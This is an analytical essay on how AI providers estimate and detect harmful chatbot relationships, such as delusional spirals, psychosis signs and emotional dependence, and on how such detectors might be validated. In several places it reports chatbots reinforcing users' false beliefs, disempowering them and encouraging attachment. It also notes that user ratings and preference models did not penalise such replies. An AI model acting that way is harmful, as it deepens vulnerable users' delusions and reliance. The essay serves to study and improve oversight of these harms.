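The 96% figure counts a rating as correct if it is within one level, which is a loose test on a four-level scale. A rater who answered "mild" every time would pass on everything except the severe cases. This matters most for the headline rates, because Opus rated about 6,000 conversations moderate for reality distortion and only about 1,140 severe. If 600 of those 1,140 were really moderate, the published severe rate would be about twice the true one, and all 600 ratings would still count as correct.

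The team also chose many conversations for this check because they looked severe, since a random sample of 50 would probably have contained none. That was reasonable, but it means the check cannot measure how often an ordinary conversation is rated severe by mistake. Truly severe conversations are so rare that even a small rate of such mistakes could inflate the count.

In the paper's separate test on 5,000 conversations, the screening step missed about 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one measure. Because Opus's ratings were the standard, conversations that both Opus and the screening model misjudged don't count as misses. If the same loss applied to the main sample, the true rates would be about 14% higher than the published ones. That correction is small compared with the uncertainty about where moderate ends and severe begins.

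The clusters also revealed some mistakes that a table of rates alone would have hidden. For authority projection, Opus was supposed to find users who treated Claude as their superior. In one sizeable group of flagged conversations, the roles were reversed, and users required Claude to call them "Master".

I would therefore trust the study's orders of magnitude and the large differences it finds between topics, but not the second digit of any rate.

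### Why approval is a poor alarm

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. If harmed users complained this way, a provider might not need to build a detector. To see whether they do, Sharma and colleagues applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations with such feedback.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. Users who showed regret after acting on Claude's advice rated those conversations below average, but users who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated theirs above average. Low ratings therefore do not identify the cases closest to a delusional spiral, because the user does not know that anything is wrong.

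People choose which conversations to rate, so the feedback does not represent all users. Each rating also applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Still, if people generally disliked being misled in this way, half a million conversations should have shown some sign of it.

The result also matters for training, which relies partly on such preferences. The team tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts that invited a disempowering answer. Choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering ones. So this model did not reward disempowering replies as strongly as users' ratings would suggest, but it did not discourage them either.

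### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) gives rates for three kinds of trouble, counting users as well as messages. OpenAI does not seem to have published newer rates since, although Platformer hoped at the time, in *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, that the company would update them within six months or a year.

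Platformer's estimate of 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania was based on 800 million weekly users. ChatGPT passed 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and now has more than 1.2 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reported that Adam Fry, an OpenAI executive, had given the same figure in early November. The last column below applies the 2025 rates to 1.2 billion users.

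| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week at the 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |

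The last column is only a rough guide to the present, because the models and the people using them have changed since October 2025. One person can also show several signs in the same week, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once.

OpenAI calls its rates an initial analysis of conversations that are hard to detect. It warns that the rates may change materially as its definitions and methods improve, and that later measurements may not be comparable with these. Because the conversations are so rare, small differences in method can change the result a lot. OpenAI also says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. The company gives no sensitivity or precision for its detectors, so outsiders cannot correct the rates themselves.

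The rates count users who show signs of distress, whatever the cause, so even perfectly accurate rates would not measure harm done by ChatGPT. Platformer points out that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, according to the National Alliance on Mental Illness. Any service with a billion users will have many who are in crisis. Attachment to ChatGPT does involve ChatGPT, but "potentially heightened" attachment is a weaker condition than attachment at the expense of work or friends.

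OpenAI also reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply from the model was desirable. This figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the prevalence estimates. It is also raw agreement, which includes agreement by chance. If the clinicians approved of half the replies, the kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54, and a more lopsided split would make it lower. The Stanford team's raters agreed at about that level on which messages were delusional, so experts seem to find it about as hard to agree on whether a reply is good as on whether a message is delusional.

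### Users, conversations and time

Anthropic's 0.076% for severe reality distortion and OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis or mania are close in size but measure different things. Anthropic's figure is the share of conversations in which Claude did something wrong, while OpenAI's is the share of users who showed symptoms, regardless of how well ChatGPT answered them.

Even if both companies had measured the same harm, converting a share of conversations into a share of users would require knowing how the conversations are spread among people. Suppose 1,000 users each have 20 conversations in a week, and 10 of those 20,000 conversations (0.05%) show signs of delusion. If all ten come from one person, 0.1% of users are affected. If they come from ten people, 1% are. In the first case one very ill person needs help, whereas the second suggests a problem with the chatbot that affects many people.

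In OpenAI's figures, signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07% of weekly users but only 0.01% of messages. If the affected users send an average number of messages, roughly one in seven of their messages shows a sign. The rest may be about recipes or homework, and a detector that sampled only those would miss the user.

The share of users who show signs of trouble also depends on how much people use the chatbot. If each conversation had a 1 in 10,000 chance of showing such signs, independently of the others, about 0.1% of people with 10 conversations a week would show them in a given week, and about 0.2% of people with 20. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that people use ChatGPT more often over time, so the weekly share could rise even if conversations became no more dangerous. The share is also higher over longer periods, since more people will have at least one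 bad week in a year than have one in any given week.

For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues did not link conversations from the same person, so they could not count users. Their 1,140 severe cases of reality distortion might come from about 1,100 people or from a few hundred.

This also means they could not see a relationship develop. Suppose someone talks to Claude for ten minutes a day in September and four hours a day in December, and stops mentioning her friends in between. Each conversation might deserve a rating of mild attachment at most. The worrying part is the change, which no single transcript contains. A very long conversation can show some of it, and a user may describe the rest, but users who haven't noticed their own decline probably won't describe it.

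Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that emerge over time, and it suggests studying users instead. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that signs of risk can be "spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations". But linking a person's conversations over months creates a record of that person, even if the provider only wants a total across users.

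### Finding weak topics and comparing models

The most direct use of totals alone is to find the topics a provider's chatbot handles badly. In the Claude study, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, although the figure in Anthropic's own chart is nearer 9.5%. The rate was around 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations. Because the software conversations lower the overall average, a team that watched only that average could miss a serious failure in relationship advice.

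Clusters can also show where a detector fails. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged each cluster with how worrying a separate model rated it. The two measures mostly matched, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers wrongly flagged the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* characters and requests for help with résumés, and they flagged only 31% of a cluster of unrestricted role play on sensitive themes. Staff can fix errors like these without learning who the users were.

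Providers can also use totals to compare versions of a model. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that broke its guidelines by 65% in difficult mental health conversations and by about 80% in conversations about emotional reliance. An imperfect detector can still measure this kind of change. If it misses a third of bad replies from both versions, the percentage reduction is still right, even though both totals are too low. But its errors have to stay the same between versions. If a new model phrases its bad replies differently, the detector may miss more of them and overstate the improvement.

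The users may also change. In the conversations with thumbs feedback, moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with the sharpest rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise took several months, which does not fit a sudden change of model very well. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or people with such problems may have become more likely to leave feedback. Sharma and colleagues found the increase within high-risk topics too, so a shift towards those topics cannot explain all of it, but they could not tell which of the other possible causes were responsible.

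A provider can control for changes in users by giving both versions of a model the same test conversations. OpenAI did this with more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, and its automated grader scored the new GPT-5 as following the guidelines in 92% of them, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI had used the same guidelines to train the model, so a large improvement is unsurprising. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesirable replies in mental health conversations.

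## Turning statistics about many users into a score for one

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, but this figure does not identify them. To find them, a provider needs a score for each user that rises with the chance that something is wrong. It can compare the user with similar users, train a model on known cases, check whether the user's history resembles earlier ones that ended badly, or measure how much the user has changed. A provider could combine these methods, but they need different data and fail in different ways.

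### Distance from similar users

The simplest score counts how many standard deviations a user is from the average of a comparison group:

z = (user's value − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much members of the group differ from one another. If similar users chat for 5 hours a week on average, with a standard deviation of 4, someone who chats for 17 hours has a z of 3. To calculate this, the provider needs only the same measurement for many people and a sensible way of grouping them, not labelled cases.

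A user's score depends on which users they are compared with. A nurse who chats at 3 a.m. after a late shift looks unusual among office workers, but the provider rarely knows who works nights. Someone who spends four hours a day with a companion app looks extreme next to ChatGPT users but may look ordinary next to other companion app users, even if many of them are harmfully reliant too. The score also misses harm that affects everyone at once. If a new model makes all its users more attached, the average rises with them and nobody stands out. And a rule that flags the top 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users will flag 12 million people, regardless of how many are in trouble.

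Time spent is the easiest thing to measure. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab examined how closely time spent is linked to harm. They ran 25 classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for emotional cues such as pet names, loneliness or requests for support. They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of that mode on at least one day.

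Power users triggered every classifier more often than other users, and some more than twice as often. But most of the roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English triggered a typical classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or never. The emotional conversations came largely from the top tenth of these users, a few of whom triggered a classifier in more than half of their conversations. In a survey with 4,076 respondents, power users were only slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend.

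The other half of the project was a randomized trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They varied whether people typed or spoke and what they talked about, and gave them questionnaires on loneliness, social life, emotional dependence and problematic use. On average, people who spent longer with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable.

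These links are weak evidence about any individual. The correlation between time spent using ChatGPT and change in social life was −0.217, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. If both quantities followed a bell curve, the tenth of participants who used ChatGPT most would include about 18% of the tenth whose social lives shrank most. A random tenth of participants would include about 10% of them.

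Daily use is also a weak predictor of one person's emotional dependence. Among people who began at the same level, each extra standard deviation of daily use went with 0.106 more points of dependence at the end, on a scale from 1 to 5. The typical error of the prediction was 0.566 points, more than five times as large. A difference of one standard deviation in the dependence people reported after the first week went with a much larger difference at the end, about 0.55 points, partly because both numbers come from the same questionnaire. Still, a provider that wants to know who is becoming dependent might learn more by asking users a few questions than by studying a month of usage logs.

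The trial's main results table lists 981 observations but 4,896 degrees of freedom, which suggests that the analysis counted each participant about five times. If so, the standard errors are too small by a factor of about 2.2. After correcting for this, the link between time and dependence would still be statistically significant, but the finding that voice users were less lonely than people who typed would not.

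The trial also can't show that time with ChatGPT caused the losses. Fang and colleagues assigned the format and the topic but let people decide how long to chat, and those with weaker social lives at the start tended to chat longer. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a smaller trial that had one. Its 183 participants either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days, and the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships.

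Participants in the MIT trial also used the chatbot lightly, averaging 5.3 minutes a day. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, or about 13 hours over the whole trial, while Allan Brooks spent some 300 hours on his formula. The results may not apply to people who use chatbots as heavily as he did.

Over a longer period, a single measurement of use seems to predict even less. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. After adjusting for starting well-being and later use, they found no clear direct link between intensity of use at the start and later well-being (−0.03 standard deviations, well within the range of chance). People who were still using chatbots intensively reported lower well-being and less time with others in person. But the indirect link between early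 use and lower well-being, through continued use, was also only about 0.03 standard deviations. And because they measured later use and later well-being in the same survey, unhappiness may have led to the use.

Time spent can help a provider decide whose conversations to check more closely, but it is a poor measure of harm by itself.

### When a pattern between users fails within one

Heavy users in these studies were, on average, worse off than light users, but that doesn't mean a particular user gets worse in the weeks when they chat more. Suppose three people record their hours with a chatbot and rate their loneliness from 0 to 10 in a light week and a heavy one.

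| User | Light week | Heavy week |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 hour, loneliness 3 | 3 hours, loneliness 2 |
| B | 5 hours, loneliness 5 | 7 hours, loneliness 4 |
| C | 9 hours, loneliness 7 | 11 hours, loneliness 6 |

Among these three people, those who use chatbots more are lonelier. A averages 2 hours of use and has an average loneliness of 2.5, while C averages 10 hours and has an average loneliness of 6.5. But each person is less lonely in their week of heavier use. This could happen if lonely people generally use chatbots more, but a long talk gives them some relief at the time. A score based on comparisons between people would rise for C in the week of heavier use, even though C was less lonely that week.

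Psychologists call a relationship ergodic if it is the same between people as within one person. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* gives height and weight as an example, because taller people tend to be heavier and a child who grows taller also gains weight. Many psychological relationships are not ergodic. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes work by Fisher and colleagues in which fear and avoidance always went together in comparisons between people, but the link varied widely within individuals. A few people seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid of it.

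*Beyond access*, a study of technology use among older adults in China, found a similar pattern. People who consistently used technology in fewer ways also had consistently more symptoms of depression. Within one person, use and symptoms changed together, but a change in use did not predict that person's later symptoms (the estimated effect was −0.01).

The closest evidence for chatbots comes from *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), which followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. When loneliness was measured with a single question about emotional isolation, increases in chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Dunn stresses in the Association for Psychological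 Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that turning to AI may make loneliness worse. That may be right, but the result depends on which questionnaire is used, so it is a weak basis for scoring an individual user.

### Learning from known cases

A provider with labelled cases can train a model to find the warning signs. The model learns from the conversations of harmed and unharmed users how much weight to give each feature when estimating the probability that a new user belongs to the harmed group. Gambling operators already do something like this with betting records. The method can detect combinations of features that no one thought to look for, but it learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, which may be something other than the harm.

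Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *AI Psychosis* with a measure they call DelusionScore. They trained a classifier on 1,500 Reddit posts from forums about experiences such as paranoia, hallucinations and feelings of unreality, and 1,500 from forums about subjects such as cooking and physics. The classifier's balanced accuracy, which gives both groups equal weight, was 93% on posts it had not seen.

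That figure measures how well the classifier can tell which kind of forum a post came from. Two people who read 100 of the posts agreed with the forum label on only 80. Some of the forums are also a poor match for delusion. One is about depersonalization, in which people feel unreal but usually know they are real, and another is about excessive daydreaming. Two of the researchers also rated turns of conversation themselves, and the score matched their ratings 76% of the time.

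The team wanted the score so they could trace how delusional language changes over a long conversation. They had no chats from real users in this group, so they simulated the chats. For each of 1,166 people who had posted at least 100 times in the mental health forums, they gave five of the person's old posts to a small version of GPT-5 and told it to reply as that person. Each simulated user then talked for 34 turns with a chatbot running on GPT-5, Llama or Qwen. For comparison, the team also simulated people who wrote similarly but did not post about mental health.

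DelusionScore runs from 0 to 1. It rose by about 0.02 per turn for the simulated users from the mental health forums and fell by about 0.013 per turn for the others. It rose fastest when the conversation turned to whether reality is fake, but it also rose on astrology and on a theme whose keywords included "warming" and "antarctica", so it was measuring more than delusion. In a further test, when the team told the chatbot the user's current score and asked it to respond accordingly, the score fell at nearly the same rate as it had risen before.

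It is hard to know how much of this would happen with real people. Unlike a real person, a simulated user cannot sleep on an idea, call a friend, or get bored and close the window. A model told to imitate worried posts may also exaggerate them more with each turn, whatever the chatbot replies. The classifier learned from the same forums as the simulated users, so a simulated user that stays in character will tend to score high. Part of the comparison group came from existing collections of real chats, so the two groups did not come from quite the same process.

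The reversal is better evidence that the chatbot's replies matter, because the simulated users were the same and only the replies changed. But it shows that a language model playing a worried person calms down when the replies are calmer, and a person with a fixed delusion may not. Shimgekar and colleagues describe the conversations as stress tests, not faithful copies of how real users' thinking develops. Developers can use them to compare chatbots, but a detector trained on them would learn to recognize simulated users.

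### Resemblance to earlier trajectories

A trajectory is the way one user's conversations change over weeks or months. A provider could store past trajectories as series of weekly measurements, find the 50 most similar to a current user's, and check how many ended in harm. If 6 did, the user's score would be 12%. This score would reflect the order of events. A user who first falls in love with a chatbot, then decides it is conscious, and then stops mentioning friends may be in more danger than a user who does the same things in a different order.

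The method needs dated histories of people who came to harm and of similar people who did not. If the collection contained only harmed users, all 50 nearest matches would be harmed and everyone would score 100%. The Stanford team's 19 logs come only from harmed users, and for radicalization there are hardly any complete logs.

Timing is another difficulty. Researchers who know how a case ended can align the histories by counting back from the crisis, but they can't know when, or whether, a current user will reach one. The first month of a spiral may look much like that of a harmless enthusiasm. Chatbots also change, and a model that contradicts its users more often than GPT-4o did would probably produce different trajectories from those in the Stanford logs.

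### Change against a person's own past

The provider can also compare each user only with their own past behavior. This avoids flagging a novelist who has always written all day or a nurse who has always chatted at night. The method requires the provider to link each person's conversations over time and to have data from enough ordinary weeks to establish what is normal for them.

For each power user with at least 14 days of activity, Phang and colleagues measured change by fitting a straight line to the daily share of conversations that triggered each classifier. Most of the lines were flat or falling, but a small group of users showed more emotional cues over time. The team could not tell whether ChatGPT or events in those users' lives caused the increase.

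For continuous monitoring, a better tool is the cumulative sum chart, or cusum, which factories use to notice when a machine is slowly going out of adjustment. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* recommends it for small shifts and gradual drift. Each week the provider works out a score z, the number of standard deviations by which some measure, such as messages sent after midnight, exceeds that user's own past average. It then updates a running total S, which starts at zero:

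S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − 0.5)

Subtracting 0.5 each week keeps ordinary fluctuations from adding up. Resetting negative totals to zero means that a quiet spring cannot cancel out a worrying summer. The detector raises an alarm when S goes above 4. Here is a user whose nights get gradually longer:

| Week | z | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, reset to 0 | 0 |
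| 2 | 0.9 | 0 + 0.9 − 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.4 + 1.4 − 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.3 + 1.8 − 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 2.6 + 2.1 − 0.5 | 4.2 (alarm) |

The alarm comes from five weeks of scores that deviate in the same direction, though no single week is extreme. A user whose habits had not changed would score at least 2.1, the highest score here, about once a year by chance.

Chance alone will sometimes produce such a run. If a stable user's weekly scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the average time between false alarms is about 335 weeks, or more than six years, according to standard tables. But 100 million stable users would still produce about 298,000 false alarms every week (100,000,000 / 335), and roughly one in seven of them would have at least one within a year.

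Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays real ones. The last two columns give the average wait for an alarm after a user's habits shift permanently.

| Alarm threshold | False alarms per week (100 million stable users) | Weeks to notice a rise of 1 standard deviation | Weeks to notice a rise of half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 298,000 | 8.4 | 27 |
| 5 | 107,000 | 10.4 | 38 |
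| 6 | 39,000 | 12.4 | 51 |

The cusum is still much better than judging each week separately. A rule that raised an alarm whenever one week's score passed 2.75 would give about as many false alarms as the cusum with a threshold of 4, but it would take 25 weeks on average to detect a rise of one standard deviation.

Real users would produce more false alarms than these tables imply. The calculation assumes that the provider knows each user's true average and standard deviation, which SigmaXL, a maker of statistical software, says is unlikely in practice. With 16 weeks of history, the estimated average will typically be off by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the estimate is that much too low, the user will trigger a false alarm every 77 weeks instead of every 335. Estimates that are too high don't make up for this, because they can prevent at most one false alarm per 335 weeks.

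The same thing happens to everyone at once if usage grows, as it has on ChatGPT. A rise of a quarter of a standard deviation across all users would bring the total to about 1.3 million false alarms a week. A user's scores are also not independent from week to week. Exams, holidays and bereavements last longer than a week, so high scores tend to come in runs. iTeh Standards' *Control charts* lists such dependence among the special situations in the international standard for cusums.

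The method also misses people who were already in trouble when their records began, because their baseline includes the trouble. If a provider kept updating each user's average to allow for general growth, the method would miss slow declines too, because the average would fall with them. Some cases develop too fast for the method to catch. Jaswant Singh Chail used Replika for only about three weeks, all of them after he had formed his plan. Many lasting changes are also harmless, such as those that follow a new job or a new baby. Because serious harm is rare, these changes would probably cause far more alarms than delusion would.

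### Safety summaries

*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a system OpenAI has built to carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. A model trained for safety reasoning writes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If someone talks one day about wanting to hurt a colleague and asks the next day when an office building is empty, ChatGPT can treat the question differently because of the note.

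This system is simpler than a cusum because it does not measure how far a user has moved from a baseline. OpenAI does not describe any comparison with other users. Other people's cases influence the system beforehand, through the model's training and the advice of psychiatrists and psychologists on when to write a note and how long it should count.

OpenAI tested the updates on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations:

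| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs within one long conversation | 50% improvement in safe responses | 16% |
| Warning signs across conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model) | 39% | 52% |

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without them.

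OpenAI does not give the starting rates for these improvements. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% safe responses to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. It also does not report how often the system raises a false alarm by writing a note about someone who is in no danger. The lower score for accuracy also matters, because a mistake in a note can affect later conversations in which the user does not know why ChatGPT has become cautious.

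The biggest gap is that the summaries leave out the harms that depend most on change over time. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and the only extensions OpenAI mentions are to areas such as biology and cybersecurity. They would not cover someone like Brooks, or a user who gradually gives up friends and work for a chatbot, unless that person also talked about hurting themselves or someone else.

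### Age prediction

OpenAI already uses patterns across many users to estimate whether a particular user is under 18. According to Engadget's *OpenAI is launching age prediction for ChatGPT accounts*, its prediction model is based on how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active, how they use ChatGPT over time and the age they have given. If the model estimates that the user may be a minor, ChatGPT restricts content such as gore and sexual, romantic or violent role play.

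OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the prediction can override the date of birth a user entered at signup. The prediction can also change, so an adult who has used the ordinary version for months may be moved to the teenage one. OpenAI then emails the user and invites them to verify their age. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, users can do this at any time with a selfie through Persona, an outside identity-checking service. Once they have, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account.

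TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the system has labelled some adults as teenagers, and that they are frustrated at having to give up privacy to correct the mistake. It is unclear how often this happens. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that OpenAI has promised regular safety reports but has not committed to including error rates for age prediction.

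Appeals would not reveal the full error rate anyway, because a 15-year-old whom the system takes for an adult has no reason to complain. If OpenAI learned only from appeals, it would keep correcting the cases where adults were stuck in the teenage version and hear little about the teenagers it had missed.

Age is nevertheless much easier to score than delusion or reliance. Everyone has a true age, and a user can settle most disputes in minutes with a photograph or an identity document. If a system wrongly marks a user as deluded, the user has no equivalent proof. A deluded person would also insist that the belief is true, and a psychiatrist's assessment is far slower, more expensive and more intrusive than a selfie.

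## Testing whether the scores are right

Because users cannot easily disprove a score that marks them as deluded or dependent, the provider has to find out how often the score is wrong before anyone acts on it. Medicine already has an order for such tests. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends that models for choosing heart drugs go from old records to data from other places and later dates, then to a silent trial, early use by doctors, a randomized trial and continued monitoring. For a detector of harmful chatbot relationships, a similar order before anyone acts would be:

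1. The score agrees with trained raters who read the same conversations.
2. It separates real cases from healthy people whose conversations look alarming.
3. It still works on conversations that took place after its development.
4. Its probabilities are right, so that about 20 of every 100 users with a score of 20% turn out to be cases.
5. It works for different languages, cultures, ages and diagnoses.
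6. In a silent trial, where the provider records flags but does not act on them, it predicts what happens to users.

The early tests are quick and the last one takes months, so it makes sense to fix a detector that fails one test before running the next.

### Agreement with trained raters

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, had three to five raters read each of 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. The raters looked for 14 behaviors, such as letting the chatbot judge whether one's feelings are justified. Their median agreement was 0.73 on a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance. This is clearly better than the roughly 0.5 that raters in other studies reached for delusion.

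Language models then detected 12 of the 14 behaviors well enough to pass the team's thresholds. They completely missed the other two, saying that one no longer needs to talk to other people (five instances in the transcripts) and returning to the chatbot compulsively (one instance). Both are rare in the transcripts, but they are among the behaviors closest to relying on a chatbot at the expense of the rest of life. For each behavior, the team also tried many combinations of model and prompt on the test conversations and reported the best result, so results on new users would probably be somewhat worse.

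Even perfect detection of these behaviors would not identify harm. Of the 114 transcripts, 72 contained at least one of the behaviors, but only 12 showed any harm linked to the chatbot. So at most one in six transcripts with signs of reliance also showed harm. The two measures also overlap, because the list of harms included dependency and attachment. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether the behaviors predict later harm.

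In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) built detectors for eight risky chatbot behaviors, including claiming emotions and asking the user to stay for the chatbot's sake. They did not try to assess the user's state of mind. In the best version, a lightweight classifier screens every reply and a language model checks the ones the classifier flags. On replies labelled by one person, precision averaged 86% and sensitivity averaged 76%.

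In real conversations that users had linked to psychological harm, the detections tended to come in runs. For example, after a chatbot encouraged attachment in one reply, its next reply was about seven times as likely as usual to do the same. Such runs might help a provider find bad conversations. But Akpinar and colleagues warn that a detection is not evidence that a user came to harm, and that nobody should use it to judge a particular person.

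The closest work from 2026 scores individual messages, so a score for a whole user still needs to be tested separately. Raters would have to read a sample of each person's history spanning several weeks, without seeing the score, and decide whether that person was in trouble.

### Difficult non-cases

Suppose a detector flags 80% of people in a delusional spiral and 2% of people who use a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets. In a test with equal numbers of each, it is right 89% of the time. If the second group were instead made up of novelists, mystics and role-players, and the detector flagged 40% of them, it would be right only 70% of the time.

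Comparing extreme cases with ordinary users makes a detector look better than it is. Something similar probably happened with DelusionScore, which was much better at telling psychosis forums from cooking forums than at matching human ratings of conversations.

The most useful non-cases are healthy people whose conversations resemble those of someone who came to harm:

| Difficult non-case | Similar real case |
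|---|---|
| Novelist drafting a thriller about a world-changing formula | Allan Brooks |
| Grieving person who asks a chatbot to imitate a dead relative and knows it is an imitation | The woman who believed she was reaching her dead brother |
| Member of a small religious group who discusses prophecy | The user who tried to found a church |
| Role-player whose character is an assassin | Jaswant Singh Chail |
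| Researcher who studies extremist manifestos | The 16-year-old attacker in Finland |

A provider could recruit such people through writers' groups, religious communities, bereavement charities and universities, and ask them to donate their logs. It should also invite some of the highest-scoring users, because they will include kinds of healthy users that nobody anticipated. A clinician has to interview everyone in both groups. Some novelists are also deluded, and labelling them healthy because they write fiction would train the detector to miss similar cases.

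Testers should prepare the cases as carefully as the non-cases, cutting each log off at the point where a warning would still have been useful, such as the end of Brooks's first week.

Nguyen and colleagues manually removed 41 transcripts that consisted only of role play before testing their detectors. A provider with millions of users would need a detector that could filter out such transcripts automatically.

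Akpinar and colleagues left requests for role play out of their training data and then tried their detectors on real Replika conversations. The classifier alone had a precision of 38%, compared with 76% on the original test. Adding the language model's check raised precision to 76%, compared with 86% originally. These Replika figures are rough because they come from a sample of only 100 flags. When the language model judged every reply without the classifier, it marked 27% of them as claims to have a physical body. Most of the marked replies contained stage directions between asterisks, as in a story.

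### Later data, calibration and subgroups

Developers often set aside a random tenth of their data for testing. With chatbot logs, that can put the same user, the same version of the chatbot and the same week's news in both the test data and the rest. A stricter test is to develop the detector on conversations up to June, say, and test it on conversations from July onwards with different users.

Accuracy can decline after that for several reasons. A new version of the chatbot may change what a spiral looks like in a log. The provider may revise its definition of delusion. Users may pick up new slang, or learn which words trigger a crisis message and avoid them.

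A provider can find out why a detector's results have changed by keeping one fixed set of labelled conversations and also labelling a new sample every month. If results change on the fixed set, the detector or the labels have changed. If they fall only on the new sample, the chatbot or its users have probably changed.

Calibration, the fourth test, compares the predicted probabilities with the share of users who are actually cases. If 200 users each have a score of 20%, about 40 of them should be cases, give or take a dozen. If only 10 are, the scores overstate the risk fourfold, even if they rank users in the right order.

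A single average can hide this problem when the harm is rare. The cheap classifier in the Microsoft study had an average calibration error of about five percentage points, while OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a useless detector that gave everyone a probability of zero would be off by only 0.07 points on average. Testers should therefore check calibration among the high scorers, since those are the people a provider would act on. They should also check it on real traffic because, as Akpinar and colleagues point out, calibration may not carry over from one set of conversations to another.

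A good overall result can also hide failures in particular groups. Nguyen and colleagues studied only English-speaking adults, so their results are weak evidence about teenagers or users who write in Hindi. A belief in spirits that is unusual in one country may be ordinary in another.

Relying on diagnoses can cause a detector to raise false alarms and miss real cases. Someone who manages schizophrenia well may often discuss old delusions with a chatbot and be flagged while healthy. Bergson and colleagues found that chatbots worsened psychosis most often in patients having their first episode, who may have no diagnosis for the provider to consider.

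These checks are imprecise when a group has few cases. If a detector finds 8 of 10 cases among Hindi speakers, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. If it finds 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%. A provider would have to deliberately look for cases in each group, since a random sample would contain hardly any.

### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the detector runs on current users but nobody acts on its flags. This tests it under real conditions without affecting what happens to users. Once a provider starts helping flagged users, those who recover because of the help look like false alarms.

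A model that does well on old data can still fail on new data. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts obstruction in infants with swollen kidneys. On the earlier data, it had a 0.90 chance of giving a randomly chosen affected infant a higher score than an unaffected one. In the silent trial that chance fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. The infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images had all shifted. After the team corrected for this, the figure rose to between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets. A detector of harmful chatbot relationships could fail in the same way after the chatbot's model is updated.

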